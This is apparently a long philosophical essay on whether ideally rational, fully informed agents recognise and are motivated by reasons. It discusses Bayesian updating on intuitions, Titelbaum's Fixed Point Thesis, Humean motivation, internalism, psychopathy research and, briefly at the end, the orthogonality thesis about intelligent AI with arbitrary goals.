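Suppose the Tuesday man reasons in this way. He gives a credence of 0.1 to the hypothesis that agony next Tuesday counts against booking the operation, and 0.9 to the rival hypothesis that it doesn't. Suppose also that it does count, so that his low credence is in the true hypothesis. (The numbers here are only an illustration.)

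He then learns that the anaesthetic often fails. The two hypotheses disagree about whether this matters, but not about how likely it was. If it had a probability of 0.6 on one of them, it had a probability of 0.6 on the other, and Bayes's theorem gives his new credence as

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.1.

The 0.6 cancels out, and so would any other figure. He could learn every fact about surgery, nerves and calendars without becoming any more confident that the agony counts.

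Now suppose, while he is imagining the operation, it strikes him that the agony *does* count against it. If he is 0.9 likely to have this intuition when the hypothesis is true and 0.2 likely when it is false, his credence rises to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18), or about 0.33. A second, independent intuition raises it to 0.69. But an intuition he was equally likely to have either way leaves his credence unchanged.

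| What he learns | Probability if the agony counts | Probability if it doesn't | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The anaesthetic often fails | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A first intuition that the agony counts | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| A second, independent intuition | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| An uninformative intuition | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

However, having an intuition is a psychological fact, so a fully informed man would know everyone else's intuitions as well as his own. Even if he had never felt that Tuesday's agony counts, he could notice that almost everyone else feels that it does. He could then infer that he probably has a reason to avoid it, much as a colour-blind man can infer from what other people say that a tomato is red.

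More information could help him in this way, but only if he already knows that people are more likely to have the intuition when it is correct. Facts about how often they have it don't establish that. From a survey he could learn that nine people in ten think the agony counts, but not how many would have thought so if it didn't. Even if people's intuitions are informative, they are far from independent when those people share a biology and an upbringing.

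A Humean will say that the man's psychology settles whether Tuesday's agony counts for him, because on Street's theory this depends on what follows from his values, and he knows what they are. But he must accept Street's theory before he can infer the answer from his values, and Parfit's theory predicts the same psychological facts.

### Certainty about necessary truths

The example also assumes that an ideal reasoner could have a credence of 0.1 in a truth about reasons. Many philosophers who believe in such truths think the basic ones are *necessary*, meaning true in every possible world. If we picture a reasoner as spreading its confidence over possible worlds, it must give a credence of 1 to whatever is true in all of them. An ideal version of the Tuesday man would then have been certain from the start that the agony counts, so he would have had nothing to learn from his intuitions.

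Standard Bayesian theory requires something similar for logic, since its axioms give every logical truth a probability of 1. In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum explains why it is hard to drop this requirement altogether. He starts from the principle that we should be at least as confident of a claim as of anything that entails it. For instance, nobody should be more confident that the Yankees will win the World Series than that they will play in it. Since every claim entails every logical truth, we should be at least as confident of a logical truth as of anything else. Some philosophers have built weaker systems, but a system that lets someone doubt "if all humans are mortal, then Socrates is mortal" may also let her be more confident that all humans are mortal than that Socrates is.

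However, the claim that Tuesday's agony counts against the booking doesn't seem to be a truth of logic, since a man can deny it without contradicting himself. So if an ideal reasoner has to be certain only of logic and mathematics, the Tuesday man can be ideal and keep his credence at 0.1. If an ideal reasoner has to be certain of *every* necessary truth, and truths about reasons are necessary, then it knows them because we have defined it that way.

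That stipulation does not explain how anyone could come to recognise a reason. Titelbaum quotes Daniel Garber's remark that failing to know the least prime number above a million should be no more irrational than failing to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds. But anyone patient enough can follow and check a procedure for finding the prime. Nobody has described a similar procedure by which the Tuesday man could get from the facts about his operation to a reason to avoid it.

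### From akrasia to the Fixed Point Thesis

Titelbaum argues, more ambitiously, that certain normative mistakes are always failures of rationality. The argument starts from *akrasia*, which is acting or believing against one's own judgement about what one ought to do or believe. Kauppinen's Anna is akratic because she thinks she should have the operation today but intends to have it tomorrow. Most philosophers agree that akrasia is irrational.

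In Titelbaum's terms, a situation *permits* an attitude if at least one rationally flawless combination of attitudes includes it. The situation *requires* the attitude if every flawless combination includes it, and *forbids* it if none does. His argument has the following steps.

1. No situation permits someone to have an attitude while believing that her situation forbids it. (He calls this the Akratic Principle.)
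2. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that some situation requires an attitude A and also permits the belief that A is forbidden.
3. Since the situation permits this belief, at least one flawless combination of attitudes includes it.
4. Since the situation requires A, that combination includes A as well.
5. So a flawless combination includes both A and the belief that A is forbidden, which contradicts the Akratic Principle.
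6. So no situation both requires an attitude and permits the belief that it is forbidden.

This covers only people who think something is forbidden when their own situation requires it. Titelbaum extends it to other mistakes, such as thinking that something forbidden is required. He argues that any well-motivated theory that allowed those mistakes would also allow the first one.

He also extends it to beliefs about other people's situations, by asking why being told a false claim about rationality doesn't make it rational to believe that claim. Suppose rationality required us to believe whatever we are told, and someone told us that it is irrational to believe what we are told. We would have to believe this, and would then hold a belief we considered irrational. An exception for claims that contradict the rule isn't enough. A woman who can see her hands might be told that either she has no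 hands or it is irrational to believe what she is told. This doesn't contradict the rule, but because she can see her hands, she would have to conclude that it is irrational to believe what she is told.

Titelbaum concludes that rules about evidence need a general exception for claims that contradict the truth about what rationality requires. He thinks the most obvious explanation is that everyone can justify such truths by reflection alone, and that no evidence from experience can outweigh this justification. Reflection works as well on another person's situation as on one's own. He calls the result the *Fixed Point Thesis*: "Mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality." The thesis applies only to truths that can be known by reflection, so someone who misremembers her evidence may be wrong about what she should believe without being irrational.

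### Misleading evidence about one's own reasoning

Brian Weatherson rejects the Akratic Principle, using a case that Titelbaum discusses. Frances correctly believes that it is right to lie to prevent a serious crime. At university, brilliant Kantian professors give her arguments against lying that are much stronger than any she can offer in reply. Then a man with an axe comes to her door looking for her flatmate, who is hiding inside. Weatherson thinks that Frances should lie and that she should believe it would be wrong to lie.

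Titelbaum replies that Weatherson can't simply stipulate both. The considerations that make it rational to believe the professors, such as their expertise and how long they have thought about the matter, also make it rational to intend to do what they advise. If those considerations are strong enough, rationality doesn't require Frances to lie. If it does require her to lie, whatever explains that requirement also gives her grounds to reject what the professors told her.

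This is a good defence of the Akratic Principle, but it doesn't help Recognition much. Suppose it is rational for Frances to follow her professors. Her flatmate's life is still a decisive reason to lie, and she knows every ordinary fact that bears on it. She would then be wrong about what she has most reason to do, despite being rational and well informed.

Evidence about one's own reasoning, called *higher-order evidence*, raises a more general problem. *Higher-Order Evidence* notes that it can come from learning that one is drugged, biased or tired, or that an equally thoughtful person disagrees. Suppose that a doctor on a night shift correctly calculates a dose of 40 milligrams from her patient's notes. A colleague then shows her convincing but misleading evidence that she is too tired to calculate reliably. She now has good evidence that the notes don't support that dose, although they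 do.

Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Enkrasia or evidentialism?*, argues that cases like this force us to choose between evidentialism and the Akratic Principle, though both are attractive. *Evidentialism*, as she defines it, is the view that rational beliefs match how strongly the evidence supports them. If evidence can be badly misleading about what it supports, evidentialism permits the doctor to believe that 40 milligrams is right while also believing that this belief is irrational. The Akratic Principle forbids holding both beliefs, and she gives up the principle.

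She shows that a more cautious rule has the same problem. This rule lets us believe something only if it is likely on our evidence and the probability that it is *not* likely is at most 0.5. This second probability might be 0.3, so that the rule permits the belief, but our evidence might also make it 0.95 probable that the second probability is above 0.5. The rule could then permit us both to hold the belief and to think that the rule forbids it.

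Lasonen-Aarnio still has to explain what seems wrong with the doctor. She says that akratic people are disposed to respond badly to a special class of conspicuous and conclusive reasons, even if each of their beliefs fits the evidence. This plausibly explains why we wouldn't trust the doctor, and it resembles Kauppinen's explanation of what is wrong with Erika the shoplifter. But whether this disposition makes the doctor irrational depends on whether rationality is getting things right or being disposed to get them right.

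Worsnip's *Evidence-Coherence Conflicts Revisited* treats responding to one's evidence as a requirement of substantive rationality and avoiding akrasia as a requirement of structural rationality. Worsnip used to think there was no answer to what we should do when the two conflict. He now argues that coherence takes precedence in cases of misleading higher-order evidence, though he can't extend his argument to every conflict. If he is right, the doctor should keep her beliefs coherent even if that means departing from her evidence. An agent can then do what it should, all things considered, while failing to respond to some of its reasons for belief.

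Field (2017), in *It's OK to Make Mistakes*, attacks Titelbaum's explanation of the Fixed Point Thesis. She asks why everyone, whatever their circumstances, should have such strong justification for believing truths about rationality that no evidence could outweigh it. It is hard to believe that these truths are too obvious to doubt when what rationality requires depends on the details of someone's situation. Philosophers who defend knowledge by pure reflection now usually allow that evidence can defeat it.

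Clayton Littlejohn has defended the thesis differently. On his view, being rational is being competent at handling reasons, and false beliefs about what rationality requires reveal incompetence. Field replies that competence can't depend on having true beliefs about these requirements. Most people have no view on whether it is rational to believe that their lottery ticket will lose, and they can reason well without one. But these people lack a view rather than hold a false one, so there is room for a more modest version of Littlejohn's defence. It would need to explain why a false view about rationality always shows that someone reasons badly, when she might reason well in practice and be wrong only in theory.

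Most of these problems would disappear for an agent that knew every ordinary fact. The doctor would know what dose her patient needed and that her tiredness hadn't affected the calculation. Frances's problem would remain, because her professors misled her about morality. However much she learned about their careers and their brains, she would still have to make a moral judgement to tell whether their advice was any good.

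### What the thesis leaves out

Even if the Fixed Point Thesis is true, it may not imply that the Tuesday man is irrational. Suppose he believes that rationality doesn't require him to mind next Tuesday's agony. If Parfit is right about what rationality requires, this belief is false, and the thesis implies that he is irrational to hold it. If Street is right, the belief is true, and the thesis doesn't imply that he is irrational to hold it. The argument from akrasia doesn't establish which of them is right.

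The thesis also rules out only *false beliefs*. Titelbaum worded it this way so that people wouldn't have to form infinitely many beliefs about rationality. But someone who has never asked himself whether Tuesday's agony counts has no false belief about this, and still fails to recognise that the agony counts.

Titelbaum's argument concerns rationality, and he thinks it would also work for reasons if a version of the Akratic Principle held for them, but Williams's petrol case makes him doubt that one does. The man with the glass has most reason not to drink, though his evidence supports believing that he has most reason to drink. Such a principle would forbid this combination of action and belief, yet his reasons for action and his reasons for belief can together support it.

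Some philosophers try to close the gap by limiting which reasons count, saying that what we ought to do depends only on facts we know or could know. On this view, the petrol has no bearing on what the man ought to do. Littlejohn's *Being More Realistic About Reasons* gives the standard example for this view. Agnes knows that ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, and a flood is coming. If she blocks the shaft they are in, she will save all ten, but if she blocks the other, they will all die. She can also partly block both and be sure of saving nine. Most people think she ought to save the nine, since she can't tell which shaft the miners are in.

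Littlejohn accepts that Agnes's ignorance matters. But he argues that no limit on which facts count will make the demands of reasons match the demands of rationality, because every such limit is either too strict or too lax. A fully informed Agnes would block the right shaft, so ignorance of this kind can't make an ideal agent miss a reason.

Safaei's argument in *Rationality and Responding to Normative Reasons* (2024) is more worrying because it doesn't seem to depend on ignorance of ordinary facts. Safaei thinks responding to a reason takes practical know-how. A person can have this know-how and still be bad at judging what her reasons are, just as a cook can make the best pie in the world while believing it is one of the worst. The person may then have a decisive reason to do something, and be able to act on it, without being in a position to know that she has it.

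A defender of Recognition could answer that a *fully* rational agent would be good at judging its reasons as well as at acting on them. That may be true, but it adds the ability to recognise reasons to the definition of rationality. We can extend Titelbaum's thesis to reasons in general only if rationality requires a fully informed agent to have correct beliefs about everything the facts count in favour of, and anyone who doubted Recognition will doubt that too.

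### Can intuitions about reasons be trusted?

In the Bayesian example, the Tuesday man made progress only on the assumption that he was much more likely to have his intuitions if they were correct than if they weren't. Sharon Street challenged that assumption in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argued against *realism*, the view that some truths about reasons don't depend on anyone's attitudes.

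Street argues that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Our ancestors did better if they cared about their children and disliked being injured. If this influence had nothing to do with the independent truths about reasons, it would have led us towards them only by an astonishing coincidence. She compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine where the boat goes. A realist might answer that our ancestors survived partly because they could recognise reasons. Street thinks a better scientific explanation is that valuing certain things made them behave in ways that helped them have surviving descendants, whether or not those things were really valuable.

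If Street is right, people would feel that future agony counts whether or not it does. The figures of 0.9 and 0.2 should then be something like 0.9 and 0.9, so the man's intuitions give him no evidence and his credence should have stayed at 0.1. Full information would undermine a person's trust in her intuitions, since she would learn where they came from. Street concludes that reasons depend on our attitudes, not that nobody knows their reasons. On her view, it is no surprise that evolution shaped both reasons and attitudes.

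David Enoch, replying for the realists, suggests that survival is at least somewhat good. Natural selection pushed our ancestors towards valuing whatever helped them survive, and so towards valuing things that really are good. Their beliefs about value would then have tended to be true, even though the truths didn't cause the beliefs. One objection is that Enoch assumes a truth about value in order to show that we are good at detecting such truths. He can answer that we also rely on our eyes when we investigate whether eyesight is reliable. But the science of vision explains how a tree causes us to see it, while Enoch's reply deliberately includes no such causal link between values and our beliefs about them. His reply shows that a realist can explain her reliability if she is right, but it gives a neutral observer little reason to think that she is.

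Other realists point to beliefs that natural selection seems unlikely to have favoured. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012) give the example of universal benevolence, since caring equally about strangers would have put our ancestors at a great disadvantage. They think people reached this principle through a general capacity for reasoning, which evolved because it was useful for other purposes. This reply works better for beliefs about strangers than for beliefs about one's own pain, which natural selection would lead us to care about. Even beliefs about strangers can be explained another way, because people who already care about their families could extend this concern by noticing that other families are much the same, without detecting any independent truth.

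Persistent disagreement is a problem even for someone who isn't persuaded by Street. Philosophers who have spent their lives thinking about reasons still disagree about cases like the Tuesday man's. Suppose a careful person has the intuition with probability 0.9 when it is correct and 0.2 when it isn't, so that she lacks it with probability 0.1 and 0.8 respectively. If, after his two intuitions, the Tuesday man consults an independent and equally reliable friend who thinks hard about the operation and doesn't have the intuition, his credence should fall from 0.69 to about 0.22.

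In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit hoped that nearly everyone who knew the facts, understood the arguments and was free from distorting influences would come to have similar beliefs about reasons. This prediction is about beliefs, whereas Smith's claim was about desires, but it is equally hard to test, because we learn nothing from people's agreement if we count them as free from distortion only when they agree with us.

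Titelbaum's Fixed Point Thesis supports a more stubborn response. He imagines Greg and Ben, who are equally good at arithmetic, working on the same problem. Greg gets it right and Ben gets it wrong. Titelbaum argues that Greg should keep his answer when he discovers that Ben disagrees, and even when a thousand better mathematicians do. If Greg deferred to them, he would come to believe that his original evidence required the wrong answer, which the thesis rules out. Many philosophers think this shows that something is wrong with the thesis.

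A natural objection is that Greg can't tell he is the one who got it right. Titelbaum replies that his principle applies only to people who did get it right, and that a principle need not show us whether we meet its conditions. The reply is fair, but it makes the principle of little use in the dispute about Tuesdays, because Parfit and Street could each claim to be the one who, like Greg, got it right.

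### Evidence as a reason

Realists also argue from something that every good reasoner does. Terence Cuneo developed a version of this argument in *The Normative Web* (2007), and it applies to the Tuesday man as follows.

1. The man weighs evidence well. When he reads that the anaesthetic often fails, he treats this as counting in favour of believing that the operation will hurt.
2. A fact that counts in favour of a belief is a normative reason for that belief. Philosophers call it an *epistemic reason*.
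3. This epistemic reason doesn't depend on what he wants.
4. So he already recognises some reasons that don't depend on his desires, and there can be no general objection to saying that such reasons exist or that an agent can recognise them.

The third step has considerable support. Worsnip considers someone who offers us a million dollars to believe that 2 + 2 = 5. We might very much want the money, but the offer wouldn't make the belief more rational. Thomas Kelly (2003) describes a person who would rather not know how a film ends but has good evidence about the ending if he overhears it. These cases make it hard to say that evidence gives us reasons only because we want to know the truth.

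Littlejohn's *Reasons and Theoretical Rationality* gives an example that seems to bring epistemic and practical reasons even closer together. Agatha was counting on her friend James, who has let her down again. This fact can be her reason both for being angry with him and for believing that he isn't a true friend. If one fact can count in favour of both a belief and an emotion, it may seem arbitrary to accept one kind of reason and reject the other.

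A Humean can reply that beliefs differ from desires. Evidence counts for or against a belief by making it more or less likely to be true, and Hume denied that preferences can be true. The failing anaesthetic makes it likely that the operation will hurt, but it can't make a desire to avoid the operation likely to be true. Agatha's anger is a harder case for the Humean, since anger seems to involve seeing someone as having done wrong. The Humean could say that evidence supports the belief that someone has done wrong, and that the rest of the anger depends on what Agatha cares about.

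The Humean can also question whether the man recognises reasons when he weighs evidence. In the Bayesian example, he changed his credence by multiplying probabilities, without needing to think about what he *ought* to believe. Sylvan's cat and young children also respond to what they perceive without thinking about reasons as such. A realist may answer that treating something as evidence is recognising a reason, even if the person never puts it into words. If so, every competent reasoner recognises some reasons.

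Recognising reasons for belief would still not guarantee that an agent recognises any other reasons. A con man may correctly take the tremor in a widow's voice as a reason to believe that she is frightened. But he can be an excellent judge of evidence without ever asking the separate question of whether her fear is also a reason to leave her alone.

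## Does recognising a reason motivate the agent?

Suppose the con man does ask whether the widow's fear is a reason to leave her alone, and correctly concludes that it is. Motivation, the claim that recognising a reason always moves an agent at least a little, implies that he will feel some inclination to stop. The Humean theory of motivation makes this doubtful. If beliefs never move people without a desire, and recognising a reason is only having a true belief about it, he could recognise this one and carry on as before.

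### Beliefs, desires and direction of fit

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a detective who follows a shopper and writes down everything he buys. If the detective has written "butter" and the basket contains margarine, the detective should correct his list. But if the shopper has "butter" on his own list, he should change what is in the basket. Beliefs are like the detective's list, because we ought to revise them when they don't match the facts. Desires are like the shopper's list, because having no butter in the basket is no reason to stop wanting some. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*.

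Michael Smith used the difference to argue for the Humean theory of motivation.

1. Anyone who acts for a reason has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world has to fit, as the basket has to fit the shopping list.
3. Desires are states of this kind, and beliefs are not.
4. So nobody acts for a reason without a desire.

An opponent might say that recognising a reason is both a belief and a desire. Smith thinks such a state would be incoherent, because the same contrary fact would have to count against it and not count against it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Margaret Little answers that the two directions of fit can apply to different propositions. The con man might believe that he *ought* to leave the widow alone and desire that he *does* leave her alone. If he keeps telephoning her, the desire is unsatisfied, but the belief may still be true.

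Many opponents of the Humean theory accept that people always act on a desire, but hold that a belief about reasons can produce that desire. They therefore don't need a state with two directions of fit. Smith's argument doesn't rule out their view, because it concerns what must be in the con man's mind when he puts the phone down, not how it got there. For this reason May (2012), in *Moral judgment and motivation*, says the crucial question is whether desires must always come before normative beliefs.

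### Roberta and Pinkerton

Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, defends the familiar claim that action requires a desire, and adds that reasoning can change our desires only if it starts from a desire we already have. On this view, the con man's belief about the widow's fear could give him a new desire only by connecting with something he already wanted.

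Stephen Darwall's Roberta seems to be a counterexample. She grows up comfortably in a small town, only vaguely aware that people elsewhere are poor. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the American South who suffer from lung disease and whose employers use violence to stop them forming a union. Shocked, she decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall thinks becoming vividly aware of the workers' suffering could motivate her even if no earlier desire explained her motivation.

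Sinhababu replies that Roberta's shock is evidence of an earlier desire. People feel shock and dismay when they learn that the world is much further from what they want than they had thought. Darwall objects that someone with a desire to relieve suffering would already have been thinking about how to do it. Sinhababu answers that he strongly wants his mother to be safe but rarely thinks about how to protect her, because nothing suggests she is in danger. Roberta's sheltered childhood could likewise have kept her concern for strangers dormant.

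He then imagines Pinkerton, who sees the same film and pictures the workers' lives just as vividly. Pinkerton dislikes working-class people and has a sadistic streak, so the film has the opposite effect on him, and he comes away wanting a summer job helping the company break the union.

Pinkerton is a good counterexample to the view that vivid imagination produces concern by itself. He is less of a problem for the view that *recognising a reason* produces concern, because nothing in the story suggests that he recognises the workers' suffering as a reason to help them.

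Sinhababu also argues that his theory is simpler. Everyone accepts that desires explain what people do when they are hungry or thirsty. If desires can explain Roberta's leaflets too, we don't need a second source of motivation. He applies the same argument to a teacher who has promised to return some essays by morning and must turn down a party to mark them. The teacher says he is doing what he has to do, not what he wants to do. Sinhababu answers that desires include aversions, which feel different from wanting something nice. The party seems exciting to the teacher, but he dreads facing his students without their essays. We already need aversions to explain why people move away from bees.

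This explanation of the teacher is plausible, but it is easy to find a desire after the event. Russ Shafer-Landau describes a woman who wrongly believes that she wants to be a lawyer, goes to law school, and leaves after a summer of carpentry. He thinks her mistaken belief led her to enrol. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a Humean can suggest that she really wanted to please her parents, or wanted a lawyer's income, without fully realising it. The Humean may be right, but if a Humean can always propose a half-conscious desire, we can't use such examples to show whether a belief ever produced a desire by itself.

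Sinhababu claims only that his theory is true of human beings, and doubts that it is true of every possible agent. Even if he is right about Roberta and the teacher, an idealised agent with a very different psychology might be moved by beliefs alone.

The Humean theory is also compatible with people acting against reasons they recognise. Sinhababu (2011), in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, discusses Korsgaard's example of Howard, who needs a course of injections now to live past fifty. Howard agrees that a long life matters more than avoiding the injections, but they horrify him and he refuses. Sinhababu suggests that Howard imagines the needle much more vividly than he imagines being sixty, and that this temporarily strengthens his aversion. Like Cullity's concert-goer, Howard may still feel some inclination to do what he thinks he should.

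### Strong and conditional internalism

A Humean can accept Motivation only by denying that recognising a reason is just having a belief. Smith noticed the same conflict in ethics. Moral judgements seem to be beliefs, and anyone who makes one seems to have some motivation to act on it. If beliefs can't motivate without a separate desire, these ideas can't both be right. Some Humeans conclude that moral judgements express desires or similar attitudes, so that someone who sincerely calls lying wrong is already motivated not to lie. Others keep the idea that moral judgements are beliefs and deny that they always come with motivation.

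How closely moral judgement is tied to motivation depends on the version of judgement internalism. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung distinguishes a strong version from a conditional one. On the strong version, an agent who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something necessarily has some motivation to do it. On the conditional version, she necessarily has some motivation if she also meets a further condition, such as being rational or psychologically normal.

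- *Strong internalism:* □(J → M)
- *Conditional internalism:* □((J and C) → M)

Conditional internalism is much weaker than strong internalism. Suppose a woman says that she ought to visit her sick brother but feels no inclination to go. If strong internalism is true, she doesn't sincerely judge that she ought to, whereas conditional internalism allows that she may sincerely judge this and be too depressed to care. It is compatible with any number of cases of sincere judgment without inclination, as long as none of the people involved meets the condition.

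Much therefore depends on which condition the agent must meet. Smith's condition is practical rationality. The philosopher Adina Roskies objects that if being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, the thesis is true by definition and says nothing about moral judgement in particular. If it means only being consistent and good at planning, the thesis is substantial, but its defenders have to explain why a consistent planner couldn't make a moral judgement and be unmoved by it. James Dreier's condition is psychological normality, which might let us predict how most people will respond, but not how someone with an unusual psychology will.

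A rationalist may need only the conditional version, since an idealised agent is rational by definition. But that version may not apply to the con man, whose skill at planning doesn't make him rational in the required sense.

Smith's main argument for internalism is that people's motivation changes when their moral judgement does. If Jones, who thinks abortion is wrong, has been protesting outside a clinic and a friend then persuades her that it is permissible, we expect her to stop. Internalists can explain this by the nature of moral judgement. Externalists, who think the link between judgement and motivation is contingent, can say that Jones wants to do what is right, and so wants different things when she changes her mind about what that is.

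Smith replies that good people care about their friends' welfare or about justice directly, and that caring only about "doing the right thing" would be a kind of fetish. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir answers that someone can want to be moral and also care about her friends for their own sake. This seems right, since ordinary decent people have both motives. The way motivation follows judgement is therefore good evidence that the two are reliably connected, but not that they are necessarily connected.

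The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that also challenges the conditional version. A woman has spent twenty years helping the sick and poor because she judges that she ought to. She then decides that she has done enough and loses all motivation to continue, although she still judges that she ought to and isn't depressed or confused. Some internalists respond by requiring only that *some* related judgements come with motivation, such as her own earlier ones or those of her community. This weaker requirement is consistent with her case, but it abandons the claim that a person who now sees what she ought to do must now be moved to do it.

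Specialists remain divided. Dung reports that, in a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 41 per cent of those working on the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards internalism and about 45 per cent favoured externalism.

### The amoralist

The usual challenge to internalism is the *amoralist*, who makes correct moral judgements but doesn't care. For example, a landlord might know that it would be wrong to put a family out on the street in January. He can explain why, and he gives his daughter good advice when she has a similar decision to make, but he evicts the family anyway. Unlike Howard, he isn't struggling against a stronger desire, because he has no inclination to let them stay.

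Externalists think such a man must be possible because we can easily imagine him. A strong internalist answers that he isn't making a genuine moral judgement. R. M. Hare suggested that such people use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense. When the landlord says that the eviction is "wrong", he means only that other people call it wrong. Another answer is that he doesn't fully understand the word. Someone blind from birth could use an instrument to apply colour words correctly, but we might still doubt that he had the same concept of red as a sighted person.

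Accepting one of these answers changes how we describe the landlord, but the family is still on the street. He can identify wrong acts as accurately as before, and knowing this doesn't protect his tenants. Strong internalism concerns what counts as a moral judgement. As Dung argues, it doesn't predict that someone who gives the right answers will act on them.

Another description of the landlord preserves Motivation. Shafer-Landau points out that someone may judge an act right without judging that she has any reason to do it. Similarly, the landlord may sincerely think the eviction is wrong but deny that its wrongness is a reason for him to stop. If he does have a reason to stop, he has failed to recognise it. Motivation covers only the reasons an agent recognises, so on this description he isn't a counterexample.

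### Do psychopaths know what is wrong?

Externalists also cite real people, including psychopaths and people with depression, as examples of amoralism (Bromwich 2013). Psychopathy is a group of personality traits that includes superficial charm, a lack of empathy and guilt, dishonesty and poor impulse control.

Young children distinguish *moral* rules from *conventional* ones. They say that talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting another child would still be wrong. In *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (1995), James Blair asked ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders about both kinds of rule. The other offenders drew the distinction, but the psychopathic offenders generally did not. The psychopathic offenders were also less likely to mention harm to a victim when explaining why something was wrong.

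The offenders in Blair's study unexpectedly treated conventional rules as though they were moral ones. This error may not show that they failed to understand moral wrongness. Blair suggested that they may have wanted to show that they had learned the rules, which would be sensible for detained offenders. It is therefore hard to tell from the study, which was also very small, whether their answers reflected what they understood or how they wished to appear.

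In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl gave 109 offenders a forced-choice task. They told the offenders in advance how many of the acts belonged in the moral category, so condemning everything was no longer a good strategy. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted the acts, but some component traits and intelligence did.

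This is better evidence that psychopathic offenders can tell which acts are morally wrong. But someone could do well on the task just by knowing which acts *other people* consider wrong whatever the rules are, so it can't distinguish a sincere judgement from Hare's inverted-commas use. The task also didn't measure whether the offenders felt any inclination to avoid the acts they had labelled wrong.

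Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies, with 4,376 participants in total. Some of these studies used *sacrificial dilemmas*, in which participants decide whether to harm one person to save several. Others used tests, based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, in which participants judge which considerations matter in a dilemma, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife. A positive correlation in the table means that people with more psychopathic traits tended to give more atypical answers.

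| Studies combined | Independent samples | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27 | 0.14 |
| Sacrificial dilemmas | 17 | 0.16 |
| Kohlberg-style reasoning | 11 | 0.10 (not statistically significant) |
| Published studies | 20 | 0.18 |
| Unpublished studies | 7 | 0.03 (not statistically significant) |

A correlation of 0.14 is small. It means that psychopathic traits accounted for roughly 2 per cent (0.14 squared) of the variation in people's answers. Results differed widely between studies, and the gap between published and unpublished work suggests that even this figure may be too high, though the gap fell just short of statistical significance.

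The result for dilemmas is also hard to interpret, because Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to sacrifice one person to save several as atypical. Many utilitarian philosophers would also accept the sacrifice after careful thought, so accepting it needn't show a failure to understand morality.

A separate analysis of six studies used a questionnaire about which concerns people consider relevant to moral judgement. People with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm, with a correlation of −0.26. This larger effect may reflect a difference in what these people *recognise* as a reason, not only in what moves them.

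Maaike Cima and colleagues found in 2010 that psychopathic offenders judged sacrificial dilemmas much as other people did, and concluded that they know right from wrong but don't care. Marshall and colleagues think this could be true, but note that people can learn the socially acceptable answer. They quote an old remark that psychopaths "know the words, but not the music". We can't tell from questionnaire answers alone whether a person knows right from wrong but lacks motivation, or has merely memorised what to say.

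Later work hasn't removed this difficulty. *Deconstructing the association between psychopathy and political orientation* (2019) found no appreciable association between psychopathic traits and a measure of moral competency. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues presented participants with 48 dilemmas and found that those with more psychopathic traits were more willing to harm others (described in PsyPost's *New scientific findings provide a deeper understanding of how psychopathic traits influence moral decisions*). Participants rated their willingness to perform each act, so they may have thought some of those acts were wrong. An externalist would expect some people to call an act wrong and still be willing to do it. But someone willing to do what they consider wrong may still feel some reluctance, which is all that Motivation requires.

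### Patients with frontal brain damage

Roskies thinks some neurological patients provide a clearer case, and calls them a "walking counterexample" to internalism. Her paper *Are Ethical Judgments Intrinsically Motivational?* (2003) draws on small clinical studies of people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she describes them as reasoning normally about moral questions and giving much the same answers as other people. But they often fail to act accordingly, and they don't show the usual change in skin conductance, a measure of sweating, in response to emotionally charged material. Roskies takes this as evidence that they lack motivation.

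Patients who suffered the damage as adults are better evidence than lifelong psychopaths in one respect. They learned moral words normally and presumably once meant by them what everyone else means, so it is harder to claim that they never understood them. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine nevertheless suggest that these patients may now use the words only in the inverted-commas sense, and also that they may be motivated after all.

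The second suggestion is hard to dismiss. A missing skin response shows that a patient isn't aroused in the usual way, but people can be motivated without much arousal, as when they pay a gas bill. Sinhababu's theory also allows for calm desires that produce little feeling but still influence what people do. A patient who behaves badly may have had a weak inclination to behave well that was outweighed by something else. To show that he had no such inclination, researchers would need to rule out even a slight effect on his choices, which is much harder than showing that he often chooses badly.

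Even a patient who clearly had no motivation might not persuade an internalist. Strong internalists can say that the patient's lack of motivation proves that his judgement isn't genuine. Conditional internalists can accept that the judgement is genuine but say that someone with this injury isn't practically rational or psychologically normal. The patients are much stronger evidence against the more ordinary assumption that people who answer moral questions as well as their neighbours do will also behave as well.

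## What each view implies for capable AI systems with arbitrary goals

People often make the same assumption about machines. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett describe an unspoken belief that better-performing AI systems will also be safer and more moral.

Philosophers usually discuss capable AI systems with arbitrary goals in terms of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal (Bostrom 2012, *The Superintelligent Will*). For example, an agent far more intelligent than any human could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or only to maximise the number of paperclips.

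Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for something more demanding. Parfit, for example, thinks the Tuesday man is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and needs only the weaker claim that this man could be very intelligent, which is hard to deny. The man could compare surgeons and plan his recovery superbly while caring nothing about pain on future Tuesdays.

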